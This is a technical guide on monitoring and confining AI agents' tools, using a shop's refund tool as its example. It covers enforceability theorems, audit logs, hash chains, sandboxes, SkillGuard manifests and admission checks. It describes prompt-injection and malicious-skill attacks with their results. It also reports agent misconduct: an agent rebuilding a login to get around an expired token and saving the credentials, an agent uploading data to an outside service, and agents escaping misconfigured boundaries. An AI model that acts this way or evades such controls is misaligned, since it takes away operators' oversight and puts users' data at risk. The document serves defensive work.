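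Ray's Theorem 1 states exactly which rules such a gate can enforce while never interfering with an agent that obeys them. Leaving aside the empty rule that permits nothing, a rule has to meet two conditions:

- It is a safety property.
- The gate's memory and the facts available to it are enough to tell a history that is still good from one that has gone bad.

The memory in Ray's model consists of a finite set of states, a limited number of stored values, and counters, including one for each recipient if needed. The facts are yes-or-no answers that the theorem assumes are correct, such as whether an address is on an approved list. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply when a language model has to judge whether an e-mail contains personal data, because the language model can be wrong.

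The conditions are sufficient because the gate tracks the history and refuses any action that would turn it from good to bad. An obedient agent never proposes such an action, so the gate never blocks the agent.

A rule must be a safety property for the gate to enforce it. If it isn't one, some infinite history breaks the rule even though, at every point along the way, it could still continue in a way that obeys the rule. An agent could propose the actions of this history one at a time. At each step, an obedient agent might have taken the same actions so far and might now propose the same next one. The gate can't distinguish the two agents, so it has to allow the action. Since this is true at every step, the gate allows the whole forbidden history.

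A gate can't guarantee the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed without obstructing some agents that would have followed it. If the gate blocks a proposed payment, it may obstruct an agent that was about to pay and then confirm. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the money is gone and the gate can't get it back. Replacing the payment doesn't help, because a different action would still obstruct the obedient agent, and an equivalent payment could also go unconfirmed.

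Ray attributes the difference from edit automata to irreversibility. This is right within the model, but a shop can queue even an irreversible payment before making it. Ray's strict version of transparency rules out the queue, because it requires an obedient agent's actions to take effect at every step just as the agent proposes them. A shop that can tolerate a delay could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, as an edit automaton would. It could also reverse the order and require confirmation before any payment, which is a safety property that an ordinary gate can enforce.

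Adding a deadline to a rule doesn't necessarily let a gate enforce it. "Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a breach can be detected as soon as the time is up. But after the payment, a gate can neither produce the confirmation nor stop time from passing. This doesn't contradict Ray's theorem, which assumes that the gate can refuse every step that could break a rule. Schneider also warned that his kind of mechanism can't enforce some safety properties. A monitor could still report the missed deadline, which may be all the shop needs.

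The calendar agent's duty to notify attendees has the same weakness. A gate can block every other action until the e-mails are sent, but if the agent does nothing more, the attendees will never hear about the change. A supplied tool that changes the event and sends the notices in one operation would be more reliable, though a mail server failure could still prevent the notices from being sent.

Caps fit Ray's conditions well. To limit what each recipient can get in a day, the gate keeps a sum s for each combination of recipient and date. When the agent proposes a payment v, the gate refuses it if s + v exceeds the cap c. Otherwise it allows the payment and adds v to s. A new date starts a new sum at zero, so nothing has to be reset. The date must come from a clock that the agent can't change, or the agent could charge today's payment to tomorrow's allowance.

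A rule that nothing may go out after a user revokes access is simpler still. The gate needs only one flag, which it sets when the user revokes access, and it blocks every message proposed after that. This is enough to enforce the rule because the first message sent after revocation would be a complete and visible breach.

### Checking whether a rule can ever fire

A mistake in writing a rule can also make it useless. The shop might set a cap but compare it with a counter that no payment increases. The gate would then apply the rule as written and never block anything. Ideally, a program would read any set of rules in advance and report whether they could ever block an action.

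Ray shows that such a program is impossible for any rule language with two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so someone could write a rule that fires exactly when a given program halts. No method can decide for every program whether it will halt, so none can decide for every rule in such a language whether it will fire. A gate can still enforce the rules, since it only has to apply them to the next action. A checker may also succeed with most of the rules people actually write, but it can't succeed with every rule the language allows.

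The problem becomes decidable if the language is more restricted. In the version Ray analyses, counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and a recipient's counter depends only on actions that name that recipient. Once a total has passed its cap, its exact size no longer matters, because it can't come down. For a cap of $10,000 in whole dollars, a checker has to consider only 10,002 values (0 to 10,000, plus one for anything higher). It also needs to examine only one recipient, because the same rule applies to each separately. The number of combinations can still be very large, but the memory needed to search them grows only polynomially with the size of the rules. This language can express spending caps, rate limits and revocation.

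Ray supplies a written proof and a program that compares the simplified counters with the real ones for short histories and caps of up to three. Ray calls the program a regression check, not a mechanized proof, so the result has not yet been independently verified.

The shop's reservation scheme falls just outside the language, because releasing the money for a failed payment lowers the total. A checker can still go through every possible value of the reserved total, because there are finitely many between $0 and $10,000 and the total never leaves that range. A designer who wants rules that a program can check in advance should therefore use counters that either never go down or can't leave a fixed range.

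## Making a tool's actions visible

A monitor can report that a tool has broken a limit only if it receives the data the limit is based on. The shop's cap on refunds is based on amounts and dates. If the log holds only the tool's name and the time of each call, the monitor can't distinguish fifty-one refunds of $190, which total $9,690 for the day and are within the cap, from fifty-one refunds of $200, which total $10,200 and exceed it.

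Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, turns this into an exact condition. Let τ be a history of events, obs(τ) the part of it that reaches the monitor, and b(τ) the correct answer to the question the monitor has to decide. The view is sufficient for that question if, for all histories τ and τ′ that could occur,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

A monitor can always answer correctly only if histories that look alike to it need the same answer. If two such histories need different answers, any reply will be wrong for one of them. When the condition holds, the monitor can in principle look the answer up. A gate that sees too little to meet the condition can still refuse whenever it is in doubt, but it will then block some permitted actions.

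Ferrando's main example is an agent that repairs faults in computer systems and sends reports outside the company. One monitor receives the name of each tool, the stage of the call, and a few yes-or-no values from trusted code, such as whether an approval is valid. The monitor can determine whether the agent had approval before a repair without needing the credential behind the approval, but it can't determine whether a report is going to a permitted address because it doesn't receive the destination.

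In a test with 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe, this monitor, used alone, let two unsafe calls through. One was a report to a forbidden address, and the other contained a secret that the yes-or-no value had wrongly marked as absent. A second monitor, which received the destination and text of reports but no approvals, missed two other unsafe calls. Together, the monitors stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe ones. In a further test, Ferrando removed the number that tied each approval to an incident, which let the agent use an approval for one incident to send a report about another. Ferrando wrote these sequences by hand, so the counts illustrate the condition but don't estimate how often real monitors fail.

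### What to record for each action

For the refund tool, a sufficient record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | r-0412, the same in every system's log | Matching the shop's entry to the payment service's |
| Tool version | Refund tool, code fingerprint 7c1e… | Finding every payment made by a faulty version |
| Caller | Customer-service agent | Separating the agent's payments from an employee's |
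| On whose behalf | The customer who opened complaint 8841 | Tracing a payment back to a request |
| Arguments | Order 5521, one vase, $200 | Daily maximum (amount); one refund per item (order and item) |
| Resource touched | Order record 5521; the account receiving the money | Payment only to the original account; no order data to outsiders |
| Gate's decision | Allowed at 14:02:11 with $6,400 already counted | Daily maximum |
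| Actual effect | $200 paid at 14:02:13, from the payment service | Daily maximum; one refund per item |

The refund tool the agent wrote takes only an order number and an amount. A record of those two arguments, the date and the outcome is enough to check the daily maximum. It doesn't show which item was refunded or which account received the money, so the shop would have to make the item a required argument and also record the instruction that reaches the payment service. Checking the rule about customer data requires a record that covers several tools, because one tool reads the order and another sends the e-mail.

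The fingerprint in the table is a hash, a short value computed from the tool's code, so it changes if the code changes. For supplied tools, a version number usually identifies the code instead. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends registering tools with a fixed version and passing the identity of the agent and the original user with each call. An agent that rewrites its own tool may not update the version number, so the harness should compute the hash itself from the file it is about to run.

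Official requirements are looser than this. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum could show that the refund tool ran but not how much it paid. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in certain products. Zhao and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

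### What the tool reports and what happened

When the refund tool finishes, code the agent wrote returns a message such as "refund sent". If that code handles errors badly, it may return the same message after the payment service has refused the payment. The tool can also report a failure when the connection fails after the money has moved. The "actual effect" field should therefore come from the payment service.

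Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical case. A firm claims that a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends, and its written policy requires an approval for the particular recipient and attachment. The agent logs what it sent, an authorization server logs approvals, and the mail gateway logs deliveries and computes a hash of each attachment. For one e-mail, all three records match. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window and the gateway's log shows the delivery, but the server has no approval. If the server's log is complete, this e-mail disproves the firm's claim. The confirmation in the chat window doesn't count because the agent's own interface recorded it and it was never tied to an approval on the server.

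Supporting the claim takes much more evidence than disproving it. The firm must show that it has captured every e-mail and an approval for each one. If the server's log for one hour is missing, Zhao and colleagues judge an e-mail sent in that hour with no recorded approval to be "undecidable". The audit then meets Ferrando's condition, because the surviving records fit both a history in which a person approved the e-mail and one in which nobody did.

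Records must also distinguish attempted actions from completed ones. If the gate blocks the fifty-first refund, the log should include the attempt, since repeated attempts may show that something is wrong with the agent, but the day's total should not include the $200. Ferrando describes a related mistake, in which a monitor treats a blocked request as a permanent violation, so the gate blocks every later request, including safe ones.

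### Where to observe

The simplest place to record an agent's actions is the tool interface, where the harness passes a call to the tool. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a component there that records each proposed action, the decision about it, any human approval and the outcome. This works well when one call has one effect. But an agent-made tool is often a script, and one call to it can read a hundred files, start other programs and contact several servers. The interface records only the call and what the script returns. Aravind's test used 14 individual calls, such as reading a file or deleting a database table, so it gives no evidence about effects hidden inside a script.

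| Place | What a record made there contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | Tool, arguments, returned result, gate's decision | What the code does between the call and the result |
| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | The request behind these events; effects on other computers |
| Network | Destinations, and the content if recorded before encryption | Changes to local files |
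| Receiving service | Effects that took place there, whichever tool caused them | The reason for them, and often which tool was responsible |

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that monitors both an agent's network messages and its activity in the operating system. The program uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, checked programs inside the core of the operating system. It copies the agent's messages to the language model before they are encrypted and the model's replies after they are decrypted, and it records the programs, files and connections that follow. It links a reply to a later event if the event comes from a program the agent started, follows within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or contains the same file name, address or command.

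In one case study, a coding agent had to download and build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent read the computer's password file and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and passed them to a second language model, which concluded that the actions didn't fit the task. At the tool interface, the attack might have looked like a successful build step.

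Tracking the agent's own programs isn't always enough. A tool can schedule a script to run an hour later, after the tool has exited, and the operating system then starts the script. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to each exchange with the model. The label passes to any file the agent then writes, and from the file to any program that later opens or runs it. In two case studies, the labels linked a delayed action to the exchange that caused it. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often their method misses links or makes false ones. False links are a danger because a label that spreads through shared files could end up on almost everything.

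The operating system has little information about what a tool's actions mean. It can show that the refund tool connected to the payment service, but the connection alone doesn't show whether the refund was $20 or $200. The payment service has the amount, and its statement includes payments from tools that bypassed the gate. If employees and the agent share one account there, though, the statement won't show who made a payment. For the refund limits, the shop's best combination is probably the gate's log and the payment service's statement, matched by a reference number. A tool that edits files would need records from the operating system instead.

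### Keeping the record out of the tool's reach

A tool that can write to the log can also change it, so some other component has to keep the record. The harness is the obvious choice, though its record may have gaps too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. It also found tool calls missing from the record in 19 of 28 runs of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for repairing software. For example, when the model requested several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply without saving either the reply or the rejection.

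Dai and colleagues then kept a second record, outside the harness, of its traffic with the model and its actions on the computer, two points that no harness can avoid. A program compared the two records, counting anything missing from the harness's record as an omission and anything found only there as an invention or a rewrite. They made one change in each of 66 records, and the program found 64 of the changes using rules fixed before the runs. The check for inventions and rewrites raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

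Language models did much worse at spotting changes without this comparison, so they are a poor substitute for a second record. On another set of 115 altered records, one model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. A second model flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals.

The outside record needs to cover both points. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. The exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it ends, exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. All these experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the comparison works over weeks of ordinary use.

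Once an entry is in the record, nobody should be able to change it unnoticed. An append-only log accepts new entries but no edits, and a hash chain makes it tamper-evident, meaning that a later change can be detected. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each row has a sequence number n, its content cₙ, the previous row's hash and its own hash:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, cₙ)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes the amount in row 20 from $200 to $20, the row's content no longer matches its stored hash, h₂₀. If they also correct h₂₀, it no longer matches the copy in row 21, and so on to the end of the log. A checker recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break.

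Someone with full control of the log could recompute every row, and the new chain would pass the check. The shop can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to a party outside its control, such as a public timestamping service. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash from the one sent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log an organization runs for itself may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the organization.

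A hash chain does not show whether a log's entries were true when they were written. Dai and colleagues gave one harness a chain over its own log and made it leave out a reply or invent a sentence in 28 runs. The chain passed the check every time. A chain also cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents with several agents, has independent recorders number every event on each channel, so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbers. This works only on channels that have a recorder. If the agent reaches the payment service by another route, the gate's numbering will show no gap.

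For that reason, the shop should compare its log with the payment service's statement every day. A payment that appears only in the statement may have bypassed the gate. If the log shows a completed payment that is missing from the statement, either the payment never went through or someone made up the log entry.

### Declared, possible and observed behaviour

A log covers only what a tool has already done. Before a tool has a log, an operator can read what its author declares, inspect its code, or watch it run in a sandbox. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces. They sampled skills of middling popularity, not just suspicious ones. A language model read every file in each skill and listed what the skill could do. An agent then ran all but three skills in a sandbox that recorded programs, tool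 calls and network activity, and a model from another company assessed most of the recordings.

Few skills declared the tools they use, and most declarations were inaccurate. Authors can list tools that the agent may use without asking the user, but this list only removes a prompt and doesn't restrict the agent. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, 770 declared any tools. Of those declarations, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% listed something it didn't need, and some did both. Only 22% matched the skill's contents. The format has no machine-readable way to declare access to passwords. Authors on ClawHub declared tools nearly twice as often as those on the other marketplace, but 88% of ClawHub declarations were incomplete, compared with 31% on the other marketplace.

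Many skills also did less in the sandbox than they were able to do. Half could run commands in a system shell, but the recordings show shell use for only 518, about one in twelve. Even that figure may overstate the skills' own shell use, because when Pandey and colleagues ran the agent without the skill for a smaller group, every run still showed shell use. A single sandbox session also exercises few of the paths through a program. For example, some skills contained a setup script that changes the agent's permanent settings, but it never ran because nothing in the skill called it.

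Reading a skill's code and running it often flagged different skills as risky. At least one method flagged 3,339 skills, but both flagged only 978 of them, or 29%. Only reading the code flagged another 1,653, and only running it flagged the other 708. This is partly because the methods detect different things, such as an outdated component in the code or a transfer of data while the skill runs. Three of the five researchers work for Metano Labs, which builds the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it. The exact percentages deserve some caution, but even if they were far off, declarations would still be a weak guide to what a skill can do.

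### What visibility costs

Making a tool's actions visible adds a modest amount of computing time. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9% on three coding tasks, and Bao and colleagues measured between 4.5% and 8% with their labels. In Ferrando's tests, writing an audit entry took less than a tenth of a millisecond. The increase in storage can be larger. The outside record of Dai and colleagues needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and took 2.78 times as much in practice because some harnesses rewrote their whole file at each step and the system kept every copy.

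Discarding log entries saves space but can change a monitor's results. One of Ferrando's rules required an approval within the last six recorded steps. If an operator drops routine entries to shorten the log, fewer recorded steps follow an old approval, and it may count as recent. Any change to what the log omits therefore means checking again that the monitor has enough information to apply its rules correctly.

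Detailed records also create a privacy risk. A log of the full arguments passed to the tool that removes personal data would contain the medical records the tool was supposed to protect, and a system that copies an agent's messages before encryption collects whatever customers have written. Ferrando's design reduces this risk by giving each monitor only the fields it needs. Zhao and colleagues likewise recommend keeping only what the decision requires in the second record and limiting access and storage time.

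Deleting private data would normally break a hash chain. The design in *aiAuthZ* avoids this by computing each row's hash from a hash of the private content, so the operator can erase the content and the chain still passes the check. But if the content is short, such as a telephone number, anyone who has its hash can recover it by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. The operator can prevent this by mixing a secret value into the content before hashing it, then destroying that value along with the data.

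The most serious drawback is delay. A monitor that reads a log can detect a payment only after the tool has made it, and using a second language model to analyse the events, as AgentSight does, adds to the delay. A few minutes' delay may be acceptable when a tool deletes a file that has a good backup, but not when it issues more refunds than it is allowed to.

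## Limiting what a tool can reach

Confinement blocks certain actions before any money moves, whatever the tool's code contains. Suppose the agent rewrites its refund tool without the line that rejects amounts above $200, then misreads a price of $45.00 as $4,500. If the payment service itself rejects refunds above $200 from this tool, the payment fails. The shop loses no money, but the customer has to wait for someone to fix the mistake.

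Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do (the blast radius). Training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Confinement caps that damage, but many agents start without it. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user.

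### Limits on the refund tool

The shop can begin by restricting the arguments the tool passes to the payment service. At present the tool passes an amount, and only the agent's own code checks it. The shop could instead supply a payment operation that accepts an order number and an item, then looks up the price and the account that paid. A tool that has to use this operation can't send money to a stranger, because the operation doesn't accept an account as an argument. But the tool also can't give a partial refund, such as 20% off for a customer who agrees to keep a chipped vase, unless the shop adds an amount argument capped at the item's price.

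In *Agent Safety is a Box*, AWS engineer Brooker uses a similar example, proposing that a gateway outside the agent allow only one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. Total refunds can then never exceed total sales, whatever the agent does. This bound is loose, since a shop with years of orders could still refund far more than $10,000 in a day. The article's sample policy is looser still, because it lets a refund agent pay any amount below $500 without counting refunds, so the agent could make a $499 refund a thousand times.

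The refund tool should get a credential, such as a password or an access token, that permits very little. It might give access only to the orders of the customer who complained, and allow refunds but no other payments. Giving the credential a short lifetime helps less than it seems to. One type of token in Microsoft's *Security overview* lasts about an hour, and a tool that paid $200 every two seconds could send $360,000 in that time. Microsoft also ties each token to a single tool call, which limits payments much more tightly.

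The refund tool needs access only to its own code, the order records and the gate in front of the payment service. A sandbox can block all other files and connections by default. *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta, 2026) describes an incident that such a block would have prevented. An agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the internet and uploaded the picture. The picture was only a test image, but Microsoft recognized that customer data could have been uploaded the same way.

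A tool limited to a list of permitted destinations can still send the wrong data to one it needs. For example, the refund tool could put a customer's address in the "reason for refund" field and send it to the payment service, which is on the list.

The strength of a sandbox also depends on how it separates programs. Containers on one computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape. For code written by agents, Microsoft chose microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. Some of this containment is becoming part of ordinary operating systems, and Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes it as a basic function of Windows. Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* explains that a developer or administrator declares which files, networks and apps an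 agent may use, and the container enforces those limits while the agent runs.

Quotas limit how much a tool can do with the access it has. If the payment service accepts at most fifty refunds a day from the tool, each of at most $200, the daily total can't exceed $10,000 even if the gate's running total is wrong. But if the average refund is $40, the shop will reach the quota after paying only $2,000. It could raise the quota to 200 refunds, but then the worst case would be $40,000 if the running total fails.

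A time limit stops a tool that is stuck in a loop. It may also stop the tool after it sends a payment but before it reads the response. The gate should treat that payment like any other unanswered payment.

The last choice is to separate reading from writing. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness with several permission modes. In read-only mode, the harness denies calls to any tool not marked read-only. In a mode for project work, it allows controlled file edits, asks before broad network or shell actions, and denies destructive commands. An agent that marks its own tools could mark them wrongly, so a database account that can only read is a firmer limit than a label. The shop could split the refund tool in two. One part would read orders through such an account, and the other would make payments but couldn't read customer records. The payment tool then couldn't leak a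 customer's address, as long as the agent passed it only an order number and an item.

### SkillGuard

The shop needs to write these limits in a form that a program can enforce. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts an idea from Android, where each app lists the permissions it needs. The system requires a permission manifest for every skill. Each entry names a capability, such as reading a file or sending data to a website, and states whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. An entry can also include constraints, such as limiting the skill to files in the project folder.

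Agent programs differ in what they call the same tool, so SkillGuard first translates each call into one of its standard capabilities. It then looks for a matching entry in the current session's permissions, which combine the operator's defaults, the skill's manifest and anything the user has approved. If the user approves a capability for the whole session, the original constraints still apply.

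Shell commands are harder to translate, because one command can read files, install software and contact a server. SkillGuard passes the command and any scripts it refers to in the project to a second, read-only agent, which lists the capabilities they need. SkillGuard checks that list against the permissions and blocks the command if the analysis fails. In one test case, an attacker has added a plausible backup step to a skill for editing Word documents, and the backup script sends the document to the attacker's server. The manifest doesn't include sending data to the web, so SkillGuard blocks the script. This check depends on the second agent reading the script correctly.

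Pan and colleagues added a disguised and an obvious malicious instruction to each of 50 skills, then tested the skills on three agent programs running fairly small models. Each cell gives the result without SkillGuard and then with it. The last column covers the legitimate tasks in the runs with disguised attacks.

| Agent program | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
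|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All three | 53 → 31 of 150 | 55 → 27 of 150 | 108 → 100 of 124 |

SkillGuard stopped somewhat less than half of the disguised attacks and about half of the obvious ones. All the lost work was on Codex CLI, where SkillGuard may have blocked legitimate steps that the manifest didn't cover. On average, the agents used about 25% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Claude Code finished 43% faster because it tended to stop after a refusal, but Codex CLI tried other ways to continue and took almost twice as long.

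Many of the remaining attacks needed no extra permission. One instructed the agent to forward every e-mail in the inbox to an outside address, which requires the same capabilities as sending an ordinary e-mail. Another had the agent replace politically sensitive words in a document it already had permission to edit. Pan and colleagues suggest restricting network permissions to particular addresses, which would help with a script that contacts an unknown server but would not prevent the changes to the document.

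The test approved every request that the manifest covered, even those marked for the user to decide. Pan and colleagues therefore regard the results as a lower bound, since a careful user might have refused some attacks. But the test also made attacks easier to block, because two of the researchers wrote each manifest from the safe version of the skill, before the attack was added. An attacker who publishes a skill could declare that it sends data to the web, and an agent that writes its own tool could declare more than the tool needs. The shop should let the agent propose a manifest, but a person or a fixed policy has to set the maximum.

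### Why a pre-approved list is not a limit

A skill file can include the line "allowed-tools: Read Grep", which lets the agent read and search files without asking for permission. The line looks like a manifest, but it doesn't restrict the skill to those tools. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the exemption lasts while the agent handles the current request, and every other tool remains available under the usual rules. If the shop put the payment tool on this list for a refund skill, the agent could make payments without asking and could still send e-mail.

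Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a separate field, "disallowed-tools", that removes tools while a skill is active. It isn't part of the common skill format, so claude.ai rejects a skill that contains it. Depending on the program, "allowed-tools" can loosen or tighten control. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines it as a list of tools "pre-approved to run" and warns that support varies. Anthropic's software development kit ignores the field, while Docker can use it to restrict the tools a skill inherits when the skill runs as a separate agent.

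Even a field that removes tools blocks only the tools it names. An agent that has lost its e-mail tool but still has a shell and an open network connection can write a script that sends e-mail. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to the network connection.

### Deriving a tool's effects from its code

SkillGuard relies on someone to declare what a skill needs. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, instead work out what a tool can do from its code. In their example, a tool's description says only that it writes text to a file, but the tool also sends the size of the text to a service that collects usage statistics.

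The design, from Brown University, uses static analysis, which examines code without running it. The analyser follows every path through the tool and records its effects, such as writing a file or sending data over the network, in a short summary called a synopsis. For the example tool, the synopsis shows that the text can reach both a file and the network. Before each call, a policy engine on the user's side compares the synopsis with the policy for the current task. If the task involves secret code and the policy forbids network access, the engine refuses the call.

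This comparison alone would block too much. The analysis has to cover every possible input, so it must treat a tool that receives a file path when it runs as able to write anywhere. A policy that permits writing only in the project folder would therefore block the tool even when the actual path is in that folder.

Adam and colleagues therefore add small sandboxes inside the tool. The developer replaces each ordinary file or network operation with a version that takes the current call's limits as an extra argument and fails if the path or address lies outside them. A second analysis verifies that the tool uses only these versions and passes the limits to them unchanged. If the developer misses an operation, the synopsis lists an unprotected effect, and the policy engine refuses the tool unless the policy explicitly allows that effect. This check would also suit tools written by agents, because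 it doesn't depend on the author being careful.

Adam and colleagues compared four arrangements in three scenarios, and each scenario had a harmless and a harmful version. They recorded sessions with two Claude Haiku models and replayed the recordings, so every arrangement received the same calls.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
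| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In one scenario, the user copies a settings file into a project and later asks the agent to publish the project on GitHub. The harmful version of the file contains a secret key. The fixed sandbox allowed both versions to be published because it had no information about the key. The combined design can hide that file from the publishing step and still allow the rest of the project to be published.

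Six cases show that the design can work, but they are too few to show how often it would. The researchers also supplied the right policy for each call, including whether the file contained a secret, and deciding on that policy may be the hardest part in practice.

The analysis also covers only code in the tool's own programming language, so it can't follow what happens inside a shell command, a database or a web service. For shell commands, the prototype keeps file changes temporary until it has checked them, and it filters network connections by domain name. But this filter can't always allow reading a post while blocking publishing one, because both may use the same domain. Similarly, checking a refund and paying one may use the same payment service. The prototype analyses tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make effects easier to trace. The agents that Shao and colleagues tested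 wrote Python. Adam and colleagues expect reliable analysis to be much harder for Python, and to reject more valid tools.

### Keeping the rules and credentials out of reach

If the code that enforces any of these limits runs where the agent's own programs run, those programs may be able to change it.

Microsoft learned this from Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. At first, the harness, tools, credentials and agent-written code shared one machine. During an early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub access token expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to its own disk for reuse. No attacker was involved, and the token's expiry limited the agent's access only briefly.

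A check before each command would not have solved the problem on that machine, because code the agent wrote could read, modify or stop the check. SkillGuard has a similar weakness. An operator turns it on by adding a command to the agent program's configuration file, so a tool that can write to that file could turn it off. SkillGuard classes such settings as protected, but that helps only if it detects the attempt to change them.

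Microsoft divided the system in two. The agent's reasoning and the rules now run in a trusted part, while the agent's code and tools run in a microVM with a narrow connection to that part. The agent can freely install software and start programs inside the microVM, but the rules and the component that blocks outgoing connections are outside it.

Moving the credentials out takes an extra step, because tools still have to log in. Applied to the refund tool, Microsoft's method would work like this:

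1. The tool asks for a credential in the usual way and receives a meaningless string, called a handle.
2. It sends its refund request with the handle attached.
3. A proxy outside the microVM checks that the handle belongs to this call, that the request is a refund going to the payment service, and that nobody has used the handle before.
4. The proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request.

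If the tool writes the handle to a log or sends it to a stranger, nobody can use the handle to make another payment. The agent also can't write a second tool that makes payments without going through the gate, because neither tool ever holds the password.

An agent can still come across secrets in the ordinary data it reads. In another incident, the agent found a customer's credential in a code repository, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. Microsoft is now piloting a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it, but the filter can remove only the secrets it detects. This is Microsoft's account of its own product and includes no failure rates, so it is better evidence for the reasons behind the design than for how well the design works.

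### Tight limits or frequent prompts

Tight limits break some useful tools. Codex CLI completed eight fewer tasks with SkillGuard, and the fixed sandbox in the Brown test blocked a settings-file change that the user had asked for. Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off a sandbox that gets in their way, such as one with no network access.

The usual alternative is to ask the user before each risky action. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* why Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built a sandbox instead. As approvals pile up, they write, users stop inspecting them carefully. Even an attentive user may not understand what a long shell command will do. SkillGuard could produce many approval prompts, because users must decide on dangerous permissions, and Pan and colleagues classed more than half of the permissions they found in marketplace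 skills as dangerous. They argue that real users would stop more attacks than their test did, but this holds only while users keep reading the prompts.

Microsoft's agent can read without approval, but a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. Mehta calls this safe but points out that it treats every change alike, and that people who approve each step are still operating the system themselves. It is better to make the permitted area safe enough for the agent to work in without asking, and to require approval only for actions outside it. In the shop, an employee would not approve each $30 refund, because the limits already contain the damage. The employee would see the order and the reason on the screen and decide only on requests above $200, which should be few enough to read properly.

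This compromise depends on the boundary being where the operator thinks it is. In 2026, agents under test at several laboratories reached real outside systems, some through misconfigured boundaries. Operators therefore have to test the boundary. The shop can run a program inside the sandbox that tries to contact the payment service directly and to open another customer's order, and confirm that both attempts fail. The boundary can change after a successful test. Microsoft found that an action it had blocked through one tool was still possible through another route, and that an outside tool server could expand what its tools did after the team had connected it. The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes a tool, a permission or a network setting.

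## Checking a new tool before it is used

A sandbox doesn't prevent a tool from doing its permitted job badly. Suppose the refund tool sends a $200 payment, gets no response and sends it again. Both payments go to a permitted destination, so the sandbox allows both, and the customer may receive $400 for a $200 vase. The gate's limit of one refund per item should block the second payment, but anyone who read the code could have found the mistake before the tool handled real money.

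An admission check looks for such mistakes before agents may call the tool. It runs once per version, whereas a gate checks every call, so the shop can use slower and more thorough methods for it.

### From a saved file to an approved tool

For the refund tool, the check could run as follows:

1. Freeze the version. The harness copies the code, with the exact versions of the packages it uses, to a folder where the agent can't write, and computes a hash of the whole. The approval applies only to that hash, so the agent can't alter the tool between the check and the first call.
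2. Scan the code. A program searches for known weaknesses, such as a password written into the code or an archive function that trusts stored paths.
3. Compare the tool's effects with its manifest. The checker lists what the code can do and what it does in a trial run, then looks for anything the manifest doesn't declare. If the manifest asks for a permission that the job doesn't need, the shop removes it.
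4. Test the tool against its contract. The tool runs in a sandbox with invented orders and a stand-in for the payment service, which accepts some payments, refuses others and sometimes doesn't answer.
5. Decide. The shop admits the tool, rejects it, or admits it with restrictions, such as a maximum of $50 per refund until an employee has reviewed the first hundred payments.

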